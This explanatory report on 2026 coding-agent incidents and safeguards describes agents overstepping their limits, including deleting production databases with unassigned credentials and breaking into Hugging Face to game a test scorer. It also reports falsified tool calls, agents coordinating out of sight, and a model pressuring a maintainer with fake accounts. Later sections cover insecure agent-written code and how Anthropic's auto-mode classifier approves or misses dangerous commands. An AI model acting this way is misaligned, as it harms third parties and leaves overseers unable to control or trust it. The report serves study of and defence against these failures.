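The waiting period is probably the easiest of these measures to adopt. The altered Nx and Cline releases and the package from Anthropic's test were each available for less than a day, so a three-day wait would have blocked them all. It would also delay genuine security fixes unless someone made an exception. A wait might not have protected Cursor's users, because the attacker bypassed the registry that records when each version appeared.

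npm's Trusted Publishing keeps tokens off developers' machines by letting a project's build system release packages without a stored token. Bloom Security found that npm identified the project by its repository's name instead of the repository's permanent ID, which left more than 1,500 packages open to attackers who had stolen no credentials. GitHub, which runs npm, fixed this on October 2, almost four months after Bloom's report. Even without that flaw, an agent with permission to change the release branch could start a release by pushing code to it, so a person still needs to approve the release on a device that the agent can't control.

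## Agents that exceed their task without an attacker

A coding agent can destroy a company's data even without an attacker. This happened in April 2026 to PocketOS, a small company that makes booking software for car-rental firms. Its founder, Jer Crane, described the loss in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

An agent in Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine job in PocketOS's staging environment, a copy of the system for testing changes. It ran into a credential mismatch and decided to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's hosting provider. It searched for and found a Railway API token, which lets software send Railway commands, in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, but the agent used it to delete the volume with a single request. The volume held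 the production database, and Railway stored the volume's backups in the same volume, so the request deleted both in nine seconds.

Crane's post places the deletion on Friday, April 24. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, gives the same date.

On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect rental cars and the firms had no record of them. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup and began rebuilding the later bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell Crane whether it could recover anything.

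Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) reproduces a message from Crane, dated April 27, confirming that Railway had recovered the data. In Railway's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab writes that the customer has "all their data" back. Crane does not state in the message how much was recovered, so only Railway's account supports the claim of a complete recovery. If that claim is correct, the harm was about three days of disruption and a great deal of manual work, not three months of lost bookings.

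### What caused the loss at PocketOS

The agent, the token, the hosting service and PocketOS itself all contributed, and a change to any one of them could have saved the database.

The agent tried to get past a minor obstacle with an irreversible deletion that nobody had asked for, using a credential that nobody had given it for the job. It could have reported the mismatch and stopped.

That choice led to the loss of the production database because the token gave access to everything in the account. Crane complains that every Railway token is "effectively root", meaning all-powerful. Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed, but concedes that the process for creating one did not make the options obvious. They are partly talking about different limits, since Railway's narrower tokens restrict which projects and environments a token can reach, while Crane also wanted to restrict which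 operations it can perform. A token confined to staging would have saved the production database, but a token for managing live domains might not have if it covered the production environment and allowed every operation there.

Railway's API carried out the deletion immediately, although its dashboard delayed the same action for 48 hours so that users could undo it. Railway has since extended the delay to the API and the backups. This is the most useful of the possible fixes because it works whether the mistaken command comes from an agent, a script or an employee.

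PocketOS kept a powerful token in a file the agent could read, and had no recent backup outside Railway. Crane says the company would never have stored the token had it known what the token could do. PocketOS also relied on written rules to keep the agent from running destructive commands, and Crane concludes that such rules are "advisory, not enforcing". Cursor advertised guardrails that could stop commands from altering production systems, but they did not stop this one. Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic about their part in the incident.

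### The Replit deletion and the Kiro outage

Fortune reported a similar loss in July 2025. Jason Lemkin, a technology entrepreneur, was trying out Replit, a service whose agent builds and runs software from a user's descriptions. The agent deleted a production database with records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies, despite a "code and action freeze" that ruled out changes to the live system. Lemkin recovered the data manually.

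The freeze evidently did not stop the agent from reaching the database. Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, called the deletion "unacceptable". He said Replit was introducing automatic separation between development and production databases, better rollback and a planning-only mode for the agent. PocketOS already had separate environments, but its token worked in both.

Amazon's case is harder to judge, because the company disputes the press account. According to a Financial Times report that Reuters summarised in February 2026, engineers at Amazon's cloud division, AWS, let its Kiro coding agent make certain changes in December 2025. The agent decided to "delete and recreate the environment", and a system that customers used was interrupted for 13 hours.

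In a rebuttal that GeekWire called unusually pointed, Amazon attributed the disruption to "user error", specifically misconfigured access controls, and "not AI". It said only one service had failed, a tool that shows customers their AWS costs, in one of 39 regions, and no customer had asked about it. A spokesperson told The Stack that Kiro requests authorisation by default and that the engineer was using a role with broader permissions than expected. Amazon also called the newspaper's claim of a second AWS outage entirely false.

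The two accounts of the December outage are compatible. The engineer's role explains how Kiro was able to delete the environment, but not why it did. In its statement, Amazon does not deny that Kiro made that decision. Amazon is right that a person with the same role could have made the same mistake. Its remedy, mandatory peer review for access to production, makes sense on either account, because a company can check an agent's permissions before it knows what the agent will decide to do.

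### Why a confession is weak evidence

After the PocketOS deletion, Crane asked the agent to explain it. The agent replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, had not checked, and had "violated every principle I was given". The Replit agent also wrote that it had panicked and run commands without authorisation.

The model writes a confession like this after the event, from a conversation that by then contains the rules, the disastrous command and a demand for an explanation. It would probably apologize and list the broken rules whatever had led it to send the command. The model has at best limited access to the computation behind its earlier output, apart from any reasoning it wrote down at the time.

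The Replit agent wrongly told Lemkin that a rollback would not work, and Lemkin then got the data back. The PocketOS agent quoted a rule against destructive commands in git, the program that records a project's version history, and argued that deleting a database was far worse. That is a sensible reading of the rule's purpose, but it doesn't show that the agent considered the rule before it acted.

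Parts of a confession can still be useful. The agent quoted rules in its confession, which suggests that they were in its prompt, and Crane confirms that they match the project's own rules and Cursor's published ones. But an investigator looking for the cause needs the record of commands and any reasoning the model produced before running them.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

Investigators had much of that evidence for the largest incident of 2026, in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. This was one of several cases that year in which agents under test attacked real outside systems. At OpenAI and Anthropic, agents that should have had no internet access reached the internet.

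On July 7, OpenAI began running ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent must use a particular flaw to break into software and retrieve a secret code. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of these tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model. Agents that got stuck on those tasks caused most of the trouble. Of the tasks that agents discussed with one another during the incident, 93% were among these 198.

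OpenAI let three outsiders examine the records on its premises for six days: Wijk and Cotra of METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They found that roughly 1,200 agents that should have worked alone had set up a message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files (*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). About 700 of the agents took part in the attack. Around 95% of those ran on an unreleased research model and the rest on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

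The agents found working Hugging Face credentials on July 10 and got into the company's servers the next day. Early on July 12, many of them stopped abruptly, probably because an outside process had shut them down. Hugging Face locked out the rest on July 13.

According to OpenAI, the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face servers, took full control of one, and obtained limited private data and credentials for the company's messaging platform. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. Hugging Face had found no tampering with public models or datasets but was still checking whether customer data was affected. The company rebuilt the compromised machines and reported the intrusion to law enforcement. Between July 13 and 19, agents also gained administrator control of one of OpenAI's own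 research clusters.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion with AI-assisted monitoring and disclosed it on July 16 without knowing whose agents were responsible. In late May, an OpenAI team had seen an agent using a message board and gaining forbidden internet access, but the leaders who handled a related security incident on July 5 did not know how significant what the team had seen was. An alert on July 19 led to an investigation. Willison (2026) recounts in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day to have some stolen credentials revoked. Hugging Face had already revoked them because of the attack, which is how OpenAI learned that its own agents were the attackers.

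### What the agents wanted

OpenAI first said the models were stealing answers. *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* (Willison, 2026) quotes the company's statement that they were "hyperfocused on finding a solution for ExploitGym". Wijk and colleagues instead think the agents had already worked out how to produce the flags, but believed a scorer would read their transcripts and reject any flag obtained the wrong way. In their view, the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked so that they could fool it.

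The agents broke into a real company's systems to pass a test. Among 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, 97 expressed interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or records of earlier attempts. The scorer was the main motive for about 60% and solutions for about 30%. These figures are rough because agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation, classified the agents' interests and motives, and the investigators did not have time to check the results in detail.

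The agents gained nothing by this, because OpenAI's version of the scorer did not read the transcripts. An agent could have passed by submitting the flag it already had.

The agents' reasoning shows that many knew the attack was out of bounds. One noted that attacking outside infrastructure went beyond its task, then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another hesitated to harm a real company until a fellow agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and it treated that message as authorisation. This resembles a prompt injection, but the message came from another agent cheating on the same test.

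Some agents refused to take part, and one vetoed a plan to email a dataset's owner because it considered this social engineering (manipulating a person to gain access). But of the 533 agents active on the board as the attack grew, over 90% joined in, and Wijk and colleagues found none that tried to alert a human.

The transcripts are better evidence than a confession because the model wrote the reasoning before it acted. However, about 7% of those the investigators examined contained tool calls that agents had falsified. All the falsifications they found were small experiments, but they could not rule out subtler ones.

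### The cases from Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check its own cybersecurity tests. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found three incidents involving six runs in all, according to its report, quoted in Willison (2026). Four of the runs affected the same organisation, and the earliest incident occurred in April. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) names the models as Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal research model.

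Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. But only a run with a live internet connection could have harmed an outsider, so if some runs had no connection, the relevant rate is higher.

Anthropic began its review on July 23, found all three incidents by the next day and notified the organisations on July 27. The two it could reach had not detected the activity. The earliest incident seems to have gone unnoticed for around three months, whereas Hugging Face caught a much larger and noisier attack within days.

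Anthropic's models had less reason to think they were doing harm. Their instructions described the environment as a simulation without internet access, so they treated the real systems they came across as part of the exercise. CRN's *5 Things To Know On Anthropic Claude Autonomous Hack* reports that in one run, the model noticed that the machine it had broken into was unrelated to the exercise, concluded that the target was real and stopped. Anthropic blames the incidents mainly on the faulty test setup and says the models did not deliberately try to escape.

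In a July test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates AI models, Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The test ran with internet access on and cyber safeguards off. A false belief does not explain this behavior. The institute reported in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) that no harm resulted.

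The institute then replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real, unrelated person. The model attacked just as often, even though it often said such an attack would be harmful when asked separately. Anthropic called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays but said more often that they were being tested, so some of the improvement may not carry over to real work.

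### Wrong guesses, broken rules and knowing harm

An agent makes a wrong guess when it misjudges what its user wants or what its action will affect. It disregards a stated rule when it takes an action that its instructions forbid. In the most serious kind of overstep, the agent pursues its goal through an action that the model's own output describes as harmful or unauthorised.

One way to tell whether an agent guessed wrong or knowingly caused harm is to give it the fact it was missing. The Anthropic model that worked out that its target was real stopped attacking, while the model in the UK institute's replay continued after learning the same fact.

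| Incident | Closest fit | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| PocketOS | Wrong guess, probably with a broken rule | By its own later account, the agent assumed the deletion would affect only staging; its rules apparently told it not to guess |
| Replit | Broken rule | The agent deleted data during a declared freeze |
| Kiro | Wrong guess, if the agent was at fault | It reportedly chose a far broader fix than its users expected; neither Amazon nor Reuters mentions a rule against it |
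| OpenAI and Hugging Face | Knowing harm, with a broken rule | Agents called the attack unauthorised in their reasoning and continued; their instructions allowed only one route to the flag |
| Anthropic's tests | Wrong guess | The instructions described real systems as a simulation |
| UK AI Security Institute | Knowing harm | The model attacked a target it knew was real, and said separately that this would be harmful |

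Some of these labels are less certain than others. The evidence that the PocketOS agent guessed wrong is mostly its own confession. In the Replit case, the freeze and the deletion are documented, but an outside observer cannot tell whether the agent ignored the freeze instruction or no longer had it in its prompt.

The harness can also be at fault. Crane describes a December 2025 case in which a user told Cursor's agent "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING" and the agent acknowledged the instruction, then ran more commands. A Cursor employee attributed this to a bug in how Cursor enforced Plan Mode, which is meant to keep the agent from making changes.

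The evidence that the agents knowingly did harm differs between the two cases. OpenAI's agents expressed their doubts in the reasoning leading up to the attack. The model in the UK test gave its judgement in answer to a separate question, so it may not have weighed the harm when it acted. However, the UK replay directly tested whether the truth about the target would change the model's behaviour.

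A clearer instruction or a label on the production database might keep an agent from guessing wrong, but it would do little to stop one that already understands that an action is forbidden.

### How the tests differed from ordinary work

Ordinary users do not create the conditions of the OpenAI test. OpenAI directed agents to break into software, gave many of them tasks that may have been impossible, and let some run for days alongside tens of thousands of others. It also left out safeguards that its customers get. In a later evaluation, its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym fell more than a hundredfold when they ran with ChatGPT's usual harness and system prompt.

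OpenAI also found that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate probably overstates how well the monitors would work in future incidents, because OpenAI had improved them using what it learned from this one.

The tests were partly realistic, since GPT-5.6 Sol is a public product and the Anthropic models had their normal safety training. Agents also get stuck in ordinary use. When the PocketOS agent met an obstacle, it looked for access that its task did not include and used what it found. OpenAI's agents did much the same on a far larger scale.

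Ordinary work is more dangerous in one respect, because an agent on a developer's machine may start with live credentials within reach. OpenAI's agents had to defeat several layers of security before they could harm another company. The PocketOS agent didn't have to break into anything, because the token was in a file it could already read. A hundredfold drop in an agent's tendency to break into systems therefore gives limited reassurance.

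## Security flaws in the code agents write

Even when an agent stays within its task, the code it writes can pass every test and still be insecure.

Suppose a developer asks for a function that lets customers download invoices from a company's website. The agent writes one that takes a file name from the customer's request, adds it to the path of the invoices folder and returns the file at that path. The tests cover an invoice that exists, one that doesn't, and one with a space in its name, and the function handles all three correctly. But in a file path, two dots stand for the folder above, so a visitor who puts them in the file name can read files outside the invoices folder, perhaps including one that holds the database password. Security engineers call this flaw path traversal. To prevent it, the function has to work out which file the name refers to and refuse anything outside the invoices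 folder.

Functional tests check that a program gives the right result for a few chosen inputs. Security requires that no possible input produce a forbidden result. Adding more functional tests barely helps, because attackers look for inputs that nobody tested. A machine-checked proof can cover every input, but only for a property that someone has specified.

Even the corrected function may be insecure. If it doesn't check who owns the invoice it returns, any customer who guesses a file name can read another customer's invoice. The developer took it for granted that customers should see only their own invoices and never told the agent.

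### From one score to two

In *Asleep at the Keyboard?*, Pearce, Ahmad and colleagues (2021) gave GitHub Copilot 89 unfinished programs to complete. About 40% of the 1,689 resulting programs were vulnerable. The researchers had designed each task so that an obvious completion could contain a well-known weakness, so the 40% figure is not an estimate for ordinary programming. They also didn't check whether the programs worked, so a download function that refused every request could have counted as secure.

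Later benchmarks therefore run the code and report how often it works and how often it both works and resists attack. In BaxBench, from 2025, a model writes the server side of a web application, which is then tested with real exploits. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced SusVibes, which uses 186 features from open-source Python projects that human programmers had first written with a security flaw and later fixed. The researchers removed each feature, asked an agent to rewrite it, and ran the project's functional tests along with security tests based on the fix. SWE-agent running Claude Sonnet 4 produced working code for 57% of the tasks, the highest share of any agent tested, and code that was both working and secure for 11.8%.

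*Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge et al., 2026) is the broadest test of 2026 models. It turns 150 real vulnerabilities into 450 tasks in seven languages, ranging from filling in one function to rebuilding a large part of a project. The instructions never mention security, and hidden tests replay an attack against the running program. Six agents produced working code for 73.6% to 91.3% of the tasks, but code that was both working and secure for only 16.4% to 25.1%.

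Newer models do better on the *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark*, a larger version of SusVibes run by Endor Labs, which sells security tools for coding agents. The benchmark has 200 tasks from 108 projects, and its prompts tell the agent to follow security best practices without saying that a flaw is likely. The best security score rose from 14.5% in February to 24% in April. It had reached 37.4% by September, according to *Better models are making agent patch review more expensive, not less* (Haynes, 2026).

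| Test | Agent and model | Working | Working and secure | Secure share of working code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | SWE-agent, Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.0% | 11.8% | 21% |
| Wu and colleagues | Claude Code, Claude Fable 5 | about 90% | 25.1% | about 28% |
| Wu and colleagues | Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.1% | 24.7% | 28% |
| Haynes | Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol | 67.6% | 20.1% | 30% |
| Haynes | Codex, GPT-6 Astra | 82.1% | 34.1% | 42% |
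| Haynes | Claude Code, Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.2% | 37.4% | 43% |

The 2025 and 2026 benchmarks consist largely of jobs that human programmers got wrong the first time, and Wu and colleagues favoured the hardest of them. The scores therefore can't show that most of the code agents write is insecure, or that agents write less secure code than people do. The security tests check for particular known attacks, so code that passes may contain other flaws.

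Memorization also distorts the scores. Wu and colleagues found that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol often reproduced a project's published code, including its flaw. A model can also remember the published fix, which *Fable 5.1 takes the top spot* (Compagna, 2026) treats as cheating. Removing such cases cut Claude Opus 5's security score from 46.4% to 32.4%, and Fable 5.1's from 41.3% to 37.4%. Scores also depend on the harness. Endor Labs measured 29% for Fable 5 in Cursor and 19% in Claude Code.

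### Rules that nobody wrote down

The agents' success depended heavily on the kind of flaw they had to avoid. In Wu and colleagues' test, the agents wrote working, secure code in 34.3% of attempts when the risk was a memory error, such as writing past the end of a list. The rate was only 2.4% when the program had to avoid sending requests to forbidden addresses, and 0.7% when it had to avoid revealing private information.

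Wu and colleagues conclude that agents secure code "as a side effect of writing it well" and don't anticipate how people will use or attack it. For example, a good programmer checks the length of a list without thinking about attackers, but the code of a download function doesn't show which customers may see which invoices.

More ordinary testing doesn't solve the problem of security flaws. In one task, Kimi K3 had to rebuild a service that imports files in YAML, a common format for settings. It wrote its own tests, found and fixed a bug with corrupt archives, and passed all 14 hidden functional tests. But it used a default loader that lets an uploaded file determine which kinds of objects the program creates, so it failed all four security tests. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol used the safe version of the loader and passed.

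### Telling the agent what secure means

The easiest remedy is to remind the agent to write secure code. When Wu and colleagues added one sentence asking for code without plausible vulnerabilities, GPT-5.6 Sol's score for working and secure code rose from 24.7% to 46.2%. Two other models gained 15 to 17 points, while DeepSeek V4 Pro gained one. The reminder barely changed how often the code worked, so there is little reason to leave it out. It did almost nothing for flaws involving private information and forbidden addresses, where the agent needs to know a rule that a general reminder doesn't contain.

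*Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (Farinha, 2026) argues that models able to write secure code still fail some of these benchmark tasks because incomplete specifications leave them to guess which protections are required. To test this, Farinha gave models a list of security requirements chosen for each task. On 28 BaxBench applications, the share of working code that resisted every exploit rose from 65% to 86%.

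That improvement is smaller than it looks, because the number of working applications fell from 26 to 21 and the number that were both working and secure rose only from 17 to 18. Some of the stricter code failed because the benchmark didn't specify what its tests required. One application, for example, required passwords of at least eight characters, but the functional test used a five-character one. A company that wanted long passwords would count that as a success. The experiment was small and took its requirements from Farinha's own security manual, so it supports the argument about specification but doesn't establish how much a company would gain.

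Agents also fail to apply lessons from one session to the next. In *PRECEPT* (Guo, Patir and colleagues, 2026), three agents fixed 85.7% of the flaws in their code when shown the security tests it had failed. In a new session, they introduced the same type of flaw 26.7% of the time, compared with 27.5% for agents that had never seen the earlier failure.

General advice made little difference. With all 218 of OWASP's secure coding principles in the prompt, the agents still introduced the flaw 24.2% of the time. Restating the relevant principle for the kind of code being written cut this to 16.7%, and stating what the code for the specific task must check cut it to 6.9%. Only someone who already knows about the danger can write guidance that specific.

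PRECEPT tries to automate part of that work. It runs an agent on practice tasks, identifies why its code failed, and rewrites the published principles to specify where each applies, what the code must check and what it must still allow. It keeps a change only if new runs suggest that it helps without breaking too much working code. On small Python tasks that the agents had not practised on, the share of working code that was secure rose from about 80% to 97.1–98.5%. The share of all attempts that produced working and secure code rose from 36.9–41.7% to 47.8–50.6%.

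The method did not make code more secure on tasks involving whole repositories. On tasks from SusVibes, 13.0% of the working code was secure with the learned principles and 13.5% without them. About half of the tasks that Guo and colleagues examined required knowledge of how the project enforces security. The agents also made a median of 108 tool calls per repository task, compared with 9 per small task, and often wrote code long after they had last read a principle. The agents all ran on a small open model, so a stronger one might make better use of the principles.

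### Scanners and second opinions

An automated check can run after the agent has written its code, so it doesn't depend on the agent remembering advice. Conventional scanners search for known patterns, such as a file name that goes straight from a web request into a path. They miss violations of a rule like "customers may see only their own invoices" unless someone has encoded the rule. *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback* (2026) tested FALCON, a tool that gives the agent a case that breaks its code and prompts it to fix the code. FALCON improved results on SusVibes by only a few points.

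A second model seems promising as a reviewer because models make different mistakes. In 44% of the tasks, at least one of Wu and colleagues' six agents wrote working and secure code, compared with 25.1% for the best single agent. But a company could reach 44% only if it could tell which of the six versions was secure.

Models are poor at that kind of judgement, at least without help. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 accepted 77.0% of the wrong work it reviewed and rejected 7.8% of the correct work. GPT-6 Astra accepted only 40.4% of the wrong work but rejected 58.4% of the correct work. Youden's J, a standard measure of how well a test separates two groups, is 1 minus the sum of the two error rates, so a perfect reviewer scores 1 and one that guesses scores 0. Opus 5.5 scored 0.15 and GPT-6 Astra 0.01. These figures cover wrong work in general, so a model told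 to look for one kind of security flaw might do better.

### Volume, flaw rates and review

A lower flaw rate can still produce more flaws if agents write enough code. If the rate halves while output triples, the number of flaws rises by half.

Better models can also produce more dangerous patches without writing more code, because more of their patches work. A developer would probably notice a patch that fails its tests, but might ship an insecure one that passes. Subtracting Haynes's security score from the functional score gives the share of tasks that ended in working but insecure code. That share rose from 47.5% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 48.0% with GPT-6 Astra, both run in Codex, and from 40.7% with Claude Fable 5 to 49.8% with Claude Fable 5.1.

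Guo and colleagues cite data showing that the share of GitHub pull requests that started as an agent's draft rose from 17% in March 2026 to more than 40% in September. If the total number of pull requests had stayed the same, the flaw rate in agents' code would have had to fall by more than half to keep the number of flaws from agents constant. Some of that code replaced human work that would have had its own flaws, so the net effect on security depends on how agents compare with human programmers, which these benchmarks don't measure.

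Low flaw rates also add up within a single program. If a program has 50 places where a flaw could occur, each with an independent 5% chance of having one, it has a 92% chance of containing at least one flaw. Jha and colleagues cite an audit that found at least one vulnerability in more than 90% of 200 applications built mainly by describing them to an AI.

*Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026) found that agents wrote less secure C and C++ code when the surrounding code was insecure. This held for all five models tested, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. A flaw that a reviewer misses may therefore make the code that agents later add around it less secure.

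People can review only a limited amount of code. Guo and colleagues cite a finding that 58.2% of agents' pull requests in popular GitHub projects received no explicit review, although a company that ships such code may be legally responsible for its defects. Claude Fable 5.1 produced 156 working patches for $672, but only 67 were secure. Haynes estimates that reviewing all 156 to find the secure ones would cost $7,800, at half an hour per patch and $100 an hour.

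On Haynes's assumptions, the review cost per secure patch fell from about $154 with Fable 5 to about $116 with Fable 5.1, because a larger share of the working patches were secure. Haynes concludes that review gets more expensive as models improve, but that is true only of the total cost, which rises because more patches reach the reviewer. The estimate assumes that a reviewer spots every flaw in half an hour, which is optimistic for flaws that experienced programmers once missed. The number of people who can do the reviews is a tighter limit than the cost.

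### Whether repair keeps pace

Agents can also find and fix flaws, including old ones that people wrote, and they can review code without fatigue. In Guo and colleagues' study, agents repaired most of their own flaws once they saw a failing security test. If agents can produce such tests in large numbers, software could become more secure even while agents keep adding flaws.

*MobileCybench* (2026) gives some evidence of this. In this benchmark, coding agents attack Android apps, and 495 automatic checks test whether an attack violated a security property, such as keeping one user's data from another. Because the checks test the property rather than a known attack, they can detect previously unreported flaws. Building and running the benchmark uncovered 23 such flaws, of which the apps' maintainers had confirmed 12 and patched 7 by publication.

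The remaining 16 had no patch, and a maintainer had to understand each report, judge whether it was real and approve a change. Agents can draft the patches, but someone still has to decide whether to trust them, and the patches join the same review queue as new features. Safety filters may slow defenders too. In Wu and colleagues' test, Anthropic's filter rejected some of Claude Fable 5's attempts.

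If maintainers only ever patched 7 of every 23 reported flaws, agents would need to find more than three flaws for each new one that shipped to stop the total from growing. The final share is probably higher, since maintainers may still patch more of the 23. To learn whether repairs are keeping pace with new flaws, researchers would have to count the flaws that agents add and remove in the same projects over the same months.

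## Approval by people and by classifiers

An approval prompt lets a person stop an agent's command before it runs. Reviewing the agent's code afterwards can't undo a command that the agent ran while writing it. When the agent repairing the login tests requests a shell command, the harness displays the command and waits for the developer to allow or refuse it.

One job can produce dozens of these requests, so Claude Code also offers a "don't ask again" option, which saves the answer as a rule and stops prompting for actions the rule covers. Allowing one exact test command adds little risk, but allowing any Python command covers programs the agent hasn't written yet. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), such rules reduce fatigue but "silently widen the trusted surface".

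### Why people stop reading prompts

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (spring 2026) reports that users approved 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts. In August, Anthropic reported 97% and took this as a sign that many users approve prompts by reflex.

A high approval rate doesn't prove that reviewers are careless. If one request in a hundred deserves a refusal, a perfect reviewer approves 99% of them, and a user who approves 97% is refusing too many. The important measure is how people respond to the few requests they ought to refuse, which is almost impossible to infer from the overall rate.

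*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of their agents' code, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Developers who knew of security incidents or risky practices did this more often than those who didn't, so knowing the danger doesn't seem to be enough to prevent careless approval. The sample wasn't representative, and people may underreport their own carelessness.

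People pay less attention to a warning each time they see it, a problem security researchers call approval fatigue. Something similar seems to happen in code review. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of agents' pull requests. Between the first and last tenth of their reviews, the approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, while average comments per review fell from 1.01 to 0.79. Approval of human-written pull requests in the same projects fell over the period, so reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general. However, the agents may have improved, which would justify some of the extra trust.

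Some prompts are also impossible to judge from their text alone. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents damaging files. The user had let actions run without prompts in 80 of them, and the prompt was uninformative in 31. For example, the request "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it lets the script do anything the user could do. Reading the prompt more carefully wouldn't help unless the user also opened the script.

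People reject more requests when they can understand what they are approving. Claude Code can present a plan in ordinary language before it starts work, and Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of these plans, compared with 3% of permission requests. Many of the rejected plans were probably harmless but not what the user wanted, though the users had evidently read them. Users can also supervise an agent by interrupting it. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* reports that experienced users interrupt more often but approve fewer individual steps.

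### How auto mode decides

Anthropic's alternative, auto mode, has a second model answer most of the prompts. Anthropic released it as a research preview on March 24, 2026, and to all Claude Code users on July 10, according to the company's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). Auto mode became the default on individual and Team plans on August 14.

Suppose the agent has fixed the login code and requests a force push, which overwrites the project's shared history. The harness first checks the user's rules. A matching deny rule blocks the command, and a narrow allow rule usually lets it run. Auto mode ignores broad allow rules, such as one for all Python commands, because they would let the most dangerous commands skip the classifier.

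If no rule applies, the harness allows actions that only read files, as well as most edits inside the project folder. Anthropic reasons that users can review those edits through version control. Nearly everything else, including the force push, goes to the classifier.

The classifier receives the user's messages, the agent's tool calls and the project's standing instructions. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations, because a persuasive explanation could lead it to a bad decision. It doesn't receive tool output either, so hostile text on a web page can't reach it directly. Anthropic acknowledges a drawback of withholding this information. If the agent cancels a job that the user never named, the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked up the job's number or made it up.

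The classifier's first pass gives a quick yes or no and errs toward blocking. If it flags the action, a second pass reasons about what the command would do, whether it falls into a forbidden category and whether the user authorised it. A force push is in a forbidden category, so the classifier checks whether a user message permits it. "Clean up the PR" shouldn't count, because the user may not have expected the agent to overwrite anything.

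When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives a reason and an instruction to find a safer approach instead of working around the block. The user can lift the block only by giving specific permission. According to Anthropic's documentation, "you can force-push" isn't enough, and the user must also name the branch. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. In an automated run with nobody to ask, the action stays blocked and the agent carries on.

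The second pass makes auto mode much less disruptive but also less safe. On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's employees, it cut the share of harmless actions blocked from 8.5% to 0.4%. On 52 real actions in which an agent had overstepped, it raised the share missed from 6.6% to 17%. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but accepted weak evidence of consent, such as the user's earlier approval of a similar action. Anthropic says auto mode is a clear improvement for people who had turned off all prompts, but arguably worse for anyone who reviews every action carefully.

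### The experiment with 1,053 testers

To find out how many people review carefully, Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, though approving it did no damage.

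Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%, including 800 that testers had approved. Testers refused just six commands that auto mode allowed, so requiring approval from both would have stopped 943, barely more than the classifier alone.

Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Approval fatigue could explain that drop, but testers who clicked quickly may also have been more likely to reach 50 prompts. Even early on, testers approved about 83% of dangerous commands, so fatigue within the session explains only a small part of the failure. They may have already had a habit of clicking "approve", or may not have understood the commands.

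The testers may also have thought there was nothing to protect, because they worked in an environment built for the study. A developer who approves a bad command can lose their own work, so the testers were probably less careful than a developer would be, though knowing that someone was evaluating them may have made them more careful. A planted command is also unrelated to the task, so a person or a classifier should notice it more easily than a real overstep.

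Anthropic paid for the study and published it a week before making auto mode the default, so it had an interest in the result. Even so, these problems would have to be severe to reverse a gap of 75 percentage points. The study is good evidence that auto mode is better than inattentive clicking, but weak evidence of how often a developer would approve a dangerous command on a production system. Willison, who is sceptical of Anthropic's claims about prompt injection, accepts that auto mode is better than constant prompts but points out that it let through 11% of the dangerous commands.

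### The comparison of real sessions

Anthropic also looked at real Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a production database, appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

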